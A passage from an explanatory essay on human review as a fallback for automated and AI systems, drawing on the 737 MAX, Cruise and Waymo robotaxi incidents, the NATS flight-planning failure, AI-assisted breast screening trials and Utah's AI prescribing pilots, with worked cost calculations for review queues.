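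On the Lion Air flight that crashed, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The pilots countered almost every push with the trim switches on their control columns, but only partly countered the last few. They were resisting the software all along, so this was not automation bias. MCAS stopped when they used the switches and started again five seconds later, and these bursts of movement may have been harder to recognise as a runaway.

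A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. The captain set the switches to cutout, moved them back, saw the problem return and disconnected the motor again. The crew worked through three checklists and landed safely, so the procedure could succeed. The Ethiopian pilots also appear to have used the cutout switches, but the stabilizer was still holding the nose down and they had to keep pulling on the column. About 32 seconds before the crash, the electric motor responded to the pilots' controls again, which suggests that someone had reconnected it. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more.

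Unlike a Simplex system, the 737 MAX did not ensure that its backup, the pilots, took over while they could still recover the aircraft. MCAS could keep moving the stabilizer while they diagnosed the problem, so the longer they took, the harder the aircraft could become to fly.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect the pilots' response. Because Boeing assumed that pilots would respond promptly, it classed an unwanted MCAS movement as a "major" hazard, which carries less strict safety requirements than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Relying on pilots as a fallback thus helped to justify weaker protection in the aircraft itself, much as Green warned about policies that promise human review.

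The board made seven recommendations to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), including that manufacturers consider every alert a fault could set off, that regulators develop proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and that cockpits show pilots which action matters most. HeraldNet's *Safety board Boeing should reconsider pilots response time* also reported a suggestion that tests include ordinary airline pilots as well as highly experienced test pilots.

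Rewriting the procedure did not prevent a second crash. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered additions to the flight manual describing the effects of a faulty sensor and instructing pilots to leave the stabilizer trim switches in cutout for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed four months later.

### A car that should have stayed still

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but struck her at 18.6 miles per hour and stopped with her underneath.

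Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes how the car's software was designed to respond after a collision. The car would either pull over out of traffic or stay where it was, depending on factors such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. The software misclassified this impact as a side collision and directed the car to pull over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from reports that Cruise commissioned. The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged the woman roughly 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

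The car pulled over as designed, which is sensible after many collisions but was wrong after this one. The software selected that procedure because it had interpreted the collision incorrectly. The car's own body had partly hidden the pedestrian from its laser sensors just before impact. A side camera captured her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them.

Remote staff could not prevent the dragging because the car was already pulling over when they connected, within five seconds of the impact. A simpler check in the car's software limited the dragging without correctly identifying the collision or the pedestrian. The software slows the car to a stop when it loses control of the car's movement, and one wheel was spinning because the woman's body was resisting the car's motion. Without this check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

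Koopman argues that the car should have needed permission from remote staff before moving again. A rough calculation supports him. Let q be the probability that someone is under the car, and suppose that dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane until somebody has checked. If staying still has a loss of 1, pulling over has an expected loss of 1,000q, so staying still is better whenever q is above 0.1 percent. After a collision with something the software has lost track of, q will often be higher than that. The result would be different if the car had stopped on a railway crossing or was on fire, so even this rule needs exceptions.

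Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems to update the collision detection subsystem. The company said an updated car would have stayed still on 2 October. It had installed the update in its supervised test fleet and promised to install it in its driverless cars before they returned to the road. Cruise estimated that without the update, a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, which is too rare for ordinary road testing to reveal. The update corrects this known mistake, but the car's response still depends on how the same subsystem classifies the collision.

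### When a procedure is likely to work

These cases suggest four conditions for trusting a fixed procedure as a fallback. The first is that someone has tested it on the cases it will receive, as they will arrive. For a learned model's fallback, this means giving real handed-over cases, with their blurred photographs, missing records and extra warnings, to the ordinary staff who will do the job. An observer should also record whether the staff follow the steps, since Ontario's hospitals show how unreliable self-reported figures may be.

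Staff must also be able to finish the procedure in the time available. A team can measure how long ordinary staff take to recognise the situation and complete the steps, then compare the longest time with the deadline. If the deadline is shorter, software has to take the first step, such as keeping a car stationary.

Practice is the third condition, and the evidence for it is suggestive. Gawande cites a programme in American veterans' hospitals that combined the surgical checklist with a day of team training. Deaths fell by 18 percent across 74 hospitals compared with others, though the decline took three months to begin. Urbach and colleagues also note that, apart from the first study, large benefits appeared only where hospitals added team training or used a much broader set of checklists. Nobody has separated the effect of the training from that of the list. When a model is good, its reviewers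 receive few cases and may go months without seeing a serious one, which makes practice both more necessary and harder to arrange. Drills with old or invented cases could provide it, as simulators do for pilots.

Finally, the procedure must not rely on the judgement that has just failed. The Cruise car's response to the collision was based on a mistaken reading of it. In the 737 MAX, the faulty sensor that triggered MCAS also produced the alerts that distracted the crews. A grader reviewing a cloudy photograph avoids this problem if she examines it herself, but not if her instructions start from the software's severity grade. Designers can look for such links by listing each step's inputs and asking whether the failure that triggered the fallback could have corrupted them.

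A procedure that meets these conditions is likely to perform as its designers expect, but may be no better than the alternative. Staff in the ProMISe trial had trained on the sepsis protocol, had time to carry it out and followed it closely, but their patients died about as often as patients whose doctors used their own judgement.

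## What review costs and what happens when many cases arrive at once

Even a sound review procedure takes time, which the organisation pays for whether or not the review changes the answer. If the model's least certain cases go to review first, each further review usually prevents fewer errors than the one before.

### Where to stop reviewing

Suppose a model decides 10,000 cases a day and makes 200 errors. The 1,000 cases with the lowest confidence scores contain 120 of those errors. If reviewers decide these cases instead and err on 5 percent, they make 50 errors where the model made 120, and the daily total falls from 200 to 130. At $20 a review, the organisation spends $20,000 a day to prevent 70 errors, or about $286 for each.

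The model makes only 30 errors on the next 1,000 cases, while reviewers would make 50. Reviewing these cases would add 20 errors and cost another $20,000.

An owner who saw only these totals might stop at 1,000, but the first thousand cases are not all alike. Suppose the 120 errors fall as follows, starting with the cases the model is least sure of:

| Cases | Model's errors | Reviewers' errors | Errors prevented | Cost per prevented error |
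|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 200 | 48 | 10 | 38 | $105 |
| 201 to 400 | 30 | 10 | 20 | $200 |
| 401 to 600 | 20 | 10 | 10 | $400 |
| 601 to 800 | 13 | 10 | 3 | $1,333 |
| 801 to 1,000 | 9 | 10 | −1 | none prevented |

The last 400 reviews cost $8,000 and prevent two errors. Whether that is worth paying depends on the harm an error does. If an error costs V, a review costs c, and the model and the reviewers err at rates e and p on a batch, then reviewing the batch pays when

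e > p + c/V

The cost rule for handing over a single case also applies to a batch. If an error costs $500, the threshold for review is a model error rate of 9 percent, which is the reviewers' 5 percent error rate plus the $20 cost of a review divided by $500. The third batch, with a model error rate of 10 percent, is worth reviewing, but the fourth, at 6.5 percent, is not. Reviewing only the first three batches, 600 cases in total, prevents 68 errors for $12,000. If an error costs $5,000, the threshold falls to 5.4 percent and the fourth batch is worth reviewing too. The fifth is not worth reviewing at any error cost, because the reviewers make more errors on it than the model does.

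To find the stopping point, an owner needs a random sample from every batch, including cases the model normally keeps, with the right answer and the reviewers' decision for each case. The result will be approximate, since a sample of 400 cases from the fourth batch would place its error rate between about 4 and 9 percent. Reviewers may err more often on the least certain cases, so the owner also needs to measure their error rate separately for each batch.

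### Waiting as a cost

A case can cause harm while it waits for a decision. Suppose each hour of waiting costs $2 and a case normally waits three hours. A review then costs $26 instead of $20, the threshold rises to 10.2 percent, and the third batch is no longer worth reviewing. If the wait grows to a day, a review costs $68 and the threshold rises to 18.6 percent, so only the first batch is still worth reviewing.

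Reviewing one case also delays the cases behind it. With 5,000 cases waiting and reviewers finishing 1,000 a day, a new case at the front of the queue delays each of the others by about a minute and a half. The extra waiting totals 120 hours and costs $240, twelve times the price of the review.

So the owner should send fewer cases to human review as the queue grows, provided the model's error rates stay the same. Those rates may change, because a queue often grows when the model starts receiving cases unlike those it was trained on.

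### One change, thousands of cases

Cases aren't independent when one change affects many of them, such as a software update to every camera in a screening programme. If each of the 10,000 cases had an independent 10 percent chance of going to review, the daily number would average 1,000 with a standard deviation of 30, and a day with 6,000 would practically never happen.

Suppose the owner sends 600 cases on an ordinary day to 20 reviewers who can each handle 50 a day. The team can review 1,000 cases a day, so it looks generously staffed. If 6,000 cases arrive one day, 5,000 are left waiting. Over a year with one such day, the average is only about 615 cases a day, so a manager who planned for the average would see no problem. The team can spare 400 reviews a day for the backlog, so clearing it takes twelve and a half days. If the ordinary load were 1,000 cases, the team would have no spare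 capacity and would never clear the backlog.

The type of trigger determines whether excess cases wait for a reviewer or go to the model. A confidence threshold sends all 6,000 cases to the reviewers, so most of the cases have to wait. A quota, such as "the 1,000 least certain cases", never overloads the reviewers, but it leaves the model to decide 5,000 cases it is badly prepared for. A quota is worse when cases can safely wait, but it may be better when waiting does more harm than a wrong answer.

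### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars are programmed to treat an intersection with a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistance agent to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution", according to its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the fire.

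Waymo (2026) filed a timeline with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Some traffic signals failed as early as noon, but for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 3 pm, Waymo began recalling cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above their usual level, agents took longer to answer, and some cars stood still at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

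The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. If each crossing had taken an agent one minute and the requests had arrived evenly over eleven hours, eleven agents could have handled them all. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The number in December may have been different, and the agents also served other cities, but the day's total alone does not explain the backlog.

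Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that one possible explanation is poor sorting and assignment of requests, which can make delays grow far beyond what a shortage of agents would cause. He also noticed that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. An agent might have to free one particular car before the cars behind it could move, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately. Long waits can also add requests to the queue, because a car that waits too long causes congestion, which makes other cars stop.

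After city supervisors held a hearing on 2 March 2026, the county transportation authority (SFCTA) wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. Waymo's filing shows that this was the number of stops, not cars. Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, during a period when 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. In more than 96 percent of them, the car drove on by itself. The rest match the city's count of 63 cars that people had to retrieve. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

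The two accounts differ more over the emergency services. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars obstructed them, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that a Waymo representative at a regulatory conference in January acknowledged only a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed first responders. In the later filing, Waymo mentions two cars that first responders moved by hand and declines to speculate about the responders' experience.

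The blackout also overloaded Waymo's hotline for first responders, so the city could not reach the company quickly either. The Voice of San Francisco reports that emergency staff called the hotline 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo apologised at the hearing, but its representatives declined to tell the supervisors how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, a figure needed to estimate the cost of the delays. Koopman, who reconstructed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure", and apparently not a software failure in the cars.

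### Letting the cars decide

Waymo responded mainly by reducing how often its cars contact remote agents. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which lets cars there cross dark intersections "more decisively". Its product director explained in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) that cars in a regionwide outage no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark signals. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert.

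Waymo has moved these cases from human agents back to the software. That makes sense if the agents' confirmations prevented few mistakes and the waiting did real harm. An agent's answer can also be wrong, as when a Waymo car passed the school bus in Austin. But the 7,000 crossings are weak evidence that the cars can manage alone, because Waymo has not separated the crossings an agent confirmed from those the car made unaided. It would be better to measure how often an agent stopped a car that would otherwise have driven into danger.

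A citywide blackout also changes which rule applies at some intersections. Police were directing traffic by hand at some of them, and a car that treats such an intersection as a four-way stop is following the wrong rule. The new arrangement also depends on someone marking the region in time. On 20 December, about five hours passed between the first dark signals and the surge in requests, but an earthquake might give no warning. It might also cut the wireless connections, in which case adding more agents would not help.

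### Flight plans by hand

Britain had a similar surge in August 2023, when software that did not use machine learning failed at NATS, the country's main provider of air traffic control. The software converts airlines' flight plans into a form that controllers can use. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to one valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

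The plan contained the code DVL, which stands for both Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France. The software mistook the American DVL for the French one while looking for the point where the flight would leave UK airspace. The aircraft then appeared to leave the UK before entering it. The software treated this as a critical error and shut down to avoid passing bad data to controllers. The backup system took over, ran the same software on the same plan, and shut down too. Both were out of action within about 20 seconds, at 8:32 on one of the busiest mornings of the year.

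Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand. On a normal day they corrected only the few plans that the software rejected, and the main control centre had seven terminals for this. In a busy period the software typically handled 800 plans an hour, while staff could process about 60. Controllers had four hours of stored data, but it became less accurate as airlines changed their plans. Airlines make more changes during a disruption because they look for other routes and times, so here too the backlog created work.

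NATS kept the operation safe by reducing the number of flights. From 11:00 it accepted 360 an hour across UK airspace, then 60 from about 12:30, and 30 from 13:00. Automatic processing resumed at about 14:30, and the last restrictions ended at 18:03. NATS's own investigation found no safety incidents and reported that about 75 percent of planned flights operated. The review estimates that the failure affected over 700,000 people, including about 300,000 whose flights were cancelled and 95,000 whose flights were more than three hours late. The total cost was probably between £75 million and £100 million.

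The aircraft were safer than the robotaxis because NATS could hold most of the excess flights on the ground. Waymo's cars were already on the streets and waited in traffic lanes.

### Spare staff and faster repairs

An organisation can employ enough people for its worst day. In the worked example, reviewing 6,000 cases in a day would take 120 reviewers instead of 20. At $20 a review, the extra 100 reviewers would cost $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year. With one surge a year, that is $7,300 for each of the 5,000 extra cases.

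NATS calculated that replacing 80 percent of the software's capacity would require about 200 more staff during the busiest seven months of the year and cost £10.75 million annually. Given the cost of the 2023 failure, this would be worthwhile only if such a failure happened at least once every seven to nine years and the staff prevented all of the damage. They probably wouldn't prevent all of it, since NATS also expected more typing errors at that scale. The review panel agreed that the expense was not justified.

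Staff on call cost less. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who led the San Francisco hearing, wants Waymo to be able to expand its workforce in emergencies. However, on-call staff need training beforehand. NATS had more terminals at its second control centre, in Prestwick, but had not trained anyone there to enter a complete flight plan.

Ending the surge sooner may be better value than handling more of its cases. NATS did not contact the software's manufacturer for more than four hours, and the manufacturer then found the solution in about 30 minutes. Calling earlier would have cost almost nothing. The specialist engineer on call also took an hour and a half to arrive. NATS estimated that keeping one on site at all times would cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year, and the panel recommended doing so only in busy periods.

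### Priority queues

A priority queue shortens the wait for urgent cases without adding reviewers. Suppose 600 of the 6,000 cases are urgent. If reviewers take the cases in random order, an urgent case waits three days on average. If they take the urgent cases first, that average falls to about seven hours, and the average wait for the others rises from three days to 3.3.

NATS similarly used its manual capacity mainly to update flights already in the air, rather than those that had not left. Waymo told the supervisors that it had created a triage system after the blackout. But somebody has to recognise the urgent cases before reviewing them, and a model that is wrong about unfamiliar cases may also be wrong about their urgency. Outside information can help. For example, if the company answers a call from a fire crew, it can learn which stalled car matters most.

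### A second automatic fallback

Software that follows a simple rule can decide cases that reviewers have no time for. Suppose that on the 5,000 waiting cases the model would make 1,500 errors (30 percent), a simple rule 500 (10 percent) and reviewers 250 (5 percent). The reviewers would need up to twelve and a half days. If a late answer is nearly as bad as a wrong one, the rule is the best choice.

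The rule has to fail in different circumstances from the model. NATS's backup had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, which protected it against broken hardware but not against a mistake in the program it shared with the main system. NATS uses different software in its most safety-critical backups, such as those for radio and radar. It told the panel that the main obstacle to doing so elsewhere was the cost of developing and checking a second program.

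The software only needed to set aside the one bad plan. NATS argued that stopping was safest because the software could not determine whether other plans were affected, but the panel disagreed, and later tests supported the panel. The 2018 version of the software had a check, unknown to NATS, that would have sent this plan to staff and continued processing the rest. The manufacturer left the check out when it rewrote the program in 2021, so a problem with one plan caused the software to hand every plan to staff.

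For a car, the second fallback could be to leave the intersection and park if no agent answers within a set time. Smith has argued for years that industry standards should define the minimum acceptable condition in which an automated car may come to rest, and that it should count against the system if the car pauses in an active lane in a way no human driver would.

### Limits on the size of the service

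The owner can also take fewer cases. If 60 percent of cases need review and the team can handle 1,000, the service can accept only about 1,670 of its usual 10,000. Keeping that limit all year would make no sense, so it has to take effect when the surge begins, or preferably before, because some cases will already be under way. NATS could not hold back aircraft that had already taken off, and Waymo let passengers finish their trips before clearing its cars from the streets.

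The California DMV can now impose such limits when public safety requires it, restricting a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules also require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported that the department barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 because cars had driven into construction zones, not because of a backlog.

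A week after that ban took effect, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet in advance, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, and paused service at around 11 am. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that several cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams. Reducing the fleet leaves fewer cars to rescue, but each car on a flooded street still needs somewhere safe to stop.

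## Whether handing cases over has reduced harm

Few fields record enough outcomes to show whether sending cases to human reviewers prevents harm. Breast screening is the best documented, because a laboratory can confirm a suspected cancer from a tissue sample, and many of the cancers that radiologists miss are diagnosed within the next few years.

### Two readers and a conference

In most organised screening programmes in Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray), according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German version. Staff take two images of each breast, and two radiologists read them independently. If either suspects cancer, both discuss the images with a head radiologist at a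 *consensus conference*. The woman comes back for further tests, such as ultrasound, only if the images still look suspicious after the conference. Of every 1,000 women in the study, about 118 had their images discussed at a conference, 42 came back for tests, 10 were recommended a biopsy and 6 had cancer.

In breast screening, a national guideline sets who looks at the images, in what order, and what happens if they disagree, but whether a shadow is suspicious is still a matter of judgement. The Scottish eye grader, by contrast, mostly counts spots. Evidence from breast screening therefore can't show whether strict written criteria work better than expert judgement.

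### Normal, suspicious and uncertain

Eisemann and colleagues' study, PRAIM, used software called Vara MG, which scores each examination and sorts it into one of three groups. The software labelled 56.7 percent of examinations normal and 1.5 percent highly suspicious. It gave neither label to the remaining 41.8 percent, which radiologists read as usual.

The "normal" label appeared in the radiologists' worklist before they opened the images. With suspicious examinations, the radiologist first read the images without help, and an alert appeared only if she found nothing. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider. Eisemann and colleagues argue that this order limits automation bias. Radiologists changed their assessment after 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, or 48 percent.

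Like the radiologists, the caseworkers in Douglas County saw the software's result only after making their own decisions, and it changed only two of those decisions in 207 reports. The comparison is rough, because the radiologists got alerts only when the software's result differed from theirs. But a risk score doesn't give a caseworker anything specific to re-examine, as a marked spot on an image does for a radiologist.

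### What PRAIM found

Between July 2021 and February 2023, 12 German sites screened 463,094 women for the study. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two radiologists used the software's viewer. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues estimated these rates:

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.7 | 5.7 |
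| Invasive cancers | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Women recalled for tests | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The detection rate was 17.6 percent higher with the software (95 percent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8 percent). The recall rate was 2.5 percent lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these would never have harmed the woman, so treating them does her no good. The increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues planned two to three years of follow-up to learn whether finding more cancers early leads to fewer dangerous ones later.

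In PRAIM, the learned model seems to have been more useful as a backup for the radiologists than they were as a backup for it, whereas safety engineers put a simple backup behind a learned model. The software's alerts led to the discovery of 204 cancers that, according to Eisemann and colleagues, the radiologists would otherwise have missed. The radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 AI-supported examinations that the software had labelled normal.

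### Radiologists who chose when to use it

Radiologists in PRAIM, which was not a randomised trial, decided for each examination whether to use the software, and some used it mainly for the easy ones. They used its viewer to read the examinations labelled normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because that program could enlarge all four images at once.

This habit can badly distort a comparison. Radiologists found cancer in 0.17 per 1,000 of the examinations labelled normal and in 14.2 per 1,000 of the others. If everyone had divided the work this way, almost no cancers would have been found in the AI group, however good the software was.

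Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given the radiologists involved and the software's label. The raw recall rate was 44.5 per 1,000 with the software and 38.4 without it, and the two became almost equal only after the weighting. The finding that recalls did not rise therefore depends on this method, which is probably sound, since a placebo analysis that should have shown no effect showed almost none.

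Radiologists could also still read every scan, so PRAIM did not test what happens when the software decides alone. Eisemann and colleagues estimated the result afterwards by treating every examination labelled normal as if nobody had read it. Reading would have fallen by 56.7 percent. Detection would still have been 16.7 percent higher than without AI, and recalls 15.0 percent lower. In the AI group, leaving those examinations unread would have meant missing the 20 cancers and avoiding 1,905 recalls, or about 95 for each cancer missed. Among the other examinations, radiologists recalled about six women for each cancer they found.

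Like CoDoC's results, the estimate assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans as accurately as before, although those scans would contain more than twice as many cancers per 1,000 as the usual mix.

The "normal" label may also have made radiologists less careful. They found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 examinations labelled normal in the AI group, compared with 0.23 where neither radiologist used the software's viewer. With the viewer, they spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations labelled normal and 30 seconds on those without a label. The detection rates are unadjusted and based on only 45 cancers, so the difference between them may be due to chance or to other differences between the groups. If the label did reduce detection, human review of these scans protects women less than one would expect.

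### Scans that nobody reads

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a trial of partial automation in Spain. Between March 2022 and January 2024, researchers put the mammograms of 31,301 women through two processes. In the ordinary process, two radiologists independently read every examination. In the AI process, software classed some examinations as low risk, and nobody read those. Two radiologists read the rest with the software's help.

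The AI process reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6 percent. It found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3, an increase of 15.2 percent. Recalls for further tests rose by 14.8 percent, and the trial failed to show that this increase was within the limit the researchers had set. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), an article from the company that makes the software, gives the recall rates as 4.8 and 5.5 percent. For every 1,000 women, the AI process therefore recalled about seven more and found one more cancer. The ordinary process recalled 7.6 women for each cancer it found, so the extra recalls found cancer at about the usual rate.

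Leaving a scan unread cannot reveal a cancer, so unless the extra detections were due to chance, they must have come from the help that radiologists received with the remaining scans. A comparison with radiologists who had the same help but read every scan would have shown how many cancers were missed because scans went unread.

ScreenPoint Medical also reports that the AI process missed 11 cancers and ordinary reading missed 54. The difference is 43, but the detection rates imply that the AI process found only about 30 more cancers, so the 11 may not include every cancer it missed. One of the two ordinary readers also missed ten of the 11, so they were probably hard to see.

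The results varied with the equipment. On ordinary digital mammograms, the AI process found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, and the recall rate rose by 1.3 percentage points. On tomosynthesis, which produces a three-dimensional image, detection and recalls stayed about the same while the workload fell by 65.5 percent. The tomosynthesis result is the better argument for leaving low-risk scans unread, because recalls did not rise.

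The trial protected participants by also putting every scan through ordinary double reading, so no woman depended on the software alone. ScreenPoint Medical says that its software's approvals in the United States and Europe do not cover use without a human reader.

### Cancers found between screenings

The number of cancers found at screening is an awkward measure of harm, because finding more of them can lead to more needless treatment. *Interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings, are better evidence that screening missed a cancer.

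In a Swedish trial called MASAI, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read by ordinary double reading or with AI. According to Lund University, the software scored each mammogram's risk, sent the mammogram to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas. At least one radiologist therefore read every scan.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (about 82 women) and 1.76 without it (about 93 women). The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers narrowly ruled out a 20 percent increase, as they had set out to do, but did not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

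If the observed rates are the true ones, reading with AI prevents one interval cancer for about every 4,800 women. A trial would need roughly 590,000 women in each group to have an 80 percent chance of confirming such a small difference.

Screening with AI found 80.5 percent of the cancers that appeared at screening or in the interval afterwards, compared with 73.8 percent without it. Finding harmless cancers also raises this figure, but the improvement held for invasive cancers alone. In both groups, 98.5 percent of women without cancer got a negative result (the specificity). AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that AI reduced screen reading by 44 percent.

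MASAI is the strongest of these studies because women were randomly assigned to have their scans go through the software. It supports using software to decide how many people should read a scan. Whether that number can safely be zero is a separate question, and it is hard to answer because recall habits differ so much between countries. *Augmentation or erosion* reports recall rates of 2.2 percent with AI and 2.0 percent without among MASAI's first 80,033 participants. Both are less than half the Spanish rates. Swedish readers may therefore miss more cancers that software could find, and make fewer needless recalls that it could prevent.

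### Prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne, with physicians as the fallback. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

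These numbers of patients are large enough to detect common mistakes but not rare ones. If physicians caught every serious error and found none among 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, or 0.6 percent if they found none among 500. The change from approving prescriptions beforehand to reviewing them later also matters, because a physician who finds an error afterwards can correct the next prescription but may be too late to help that patient.

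Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months and forbids Nolla to use its terms of service to escape liability for harm that its AI causes. This partly answers Green's objection that human review lets companies pass the blame to reviewers. No data on patient outcomes had appeared by early December 2026, two months after the approval.

The state's earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, has produced some figures. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported results from the first five months. For every 1,000 requests, they work out as follows:

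| AI's decision | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) |
| Hand over to a physician | 280 | 193 | 87 (thought it overcautious) |

A second physician then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that at least one of the two physicians supported the renewal in 97 percent of cases, up from 91 percent after the first review. But the second review could only raise the figure, because it left out the renewals that the first physician had approved. A second physician would probably have questioned some of those.

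Doctronic's own physicians supplied these data, and they judged each request from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI had failed to ask about a new symptom, the physician might not have learned of it either. The state has started an independent review. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that most disagreements involved mild risks.

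Agreement between physicians and an AI system does little to show whether patients were better off. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in a status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, so a physician had to authorise every renewal. The safety record therefore covers the AI and physicians working together.

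Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests, which would save physicians some needless reviews. But a physician's opinion that a review was unnecessary is weak evidence that the patient would have been safe without it, and nobody has published what happened to these patients.

### Three claims about benefit

People who say that human review works may be making any of three claims:

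- The combined system does better than people alone.
- The combined system does better than the model alone.
- The human procedure does better than the model on the cases handed over.

Only the last is a direct reason to trust the procedure as a fallback, and the first can be true when it is false. Suppose a model is confident about 9,000 of 10,000 scans and hands over the rest:

| Who decides | Errors on 9,000 confident cases | Errors on 1,000 uncertain cases | Total |
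|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 270 | 120 | 390 |
| Model alone | 90 | 100 | 190 |
| Model, with people deciding uncertain cases | 90 | 120 | 210 |

The combined system makes far fewer errors than people alone, so a trial comparing it with ordinary practice would be a success. But compared with letting the model decide every case, handing cases over adds 20 errors and requires 1,000 human reviews.

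PRAIM, the Spanish trial and MASAI all compared a combined system with double reading, so they test only whether the combination does better than people alone. The model might also have done better than people without their help. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's software with the first human reader, rather than with two readers and a conference, on 115,973 British mammograms. The software found 54.1 percent of cancers that appeared within 39 months, and the reader found 43.7 percent. The software cleared 94.3 percent of women without cancer, and the reader 95.2 percent.

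An earlier study of old German scans did include the model alone. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* gives these results:

| Who decides | Cancers found | Women without cancer cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Average radiologist without AI | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Software and radiologist together | 89.8% | 94.4% |

The software and radiologists together did better than either alone, as CoDoC did in its tests on past mammograms. If the software decides its confident cases the same way with or without a fallback, the improvement over the software alone must come from the radiologists' work on the cases handed over.

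This inference is weaker in the German study because the software also helped during the radiologist's review, and part of the improvement may come from that help. The study was also retrospective and did not test radiologists who receive mostly difficult scans all day.

Some other studies had an arm in which software decided alone. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of ways to combine software and radiologists, lists a 2023 study of this kind by Dembrower. Such an arm can test whether the combined system does better than software alone, but an overall result does not show how each performed on the uncertain scans.

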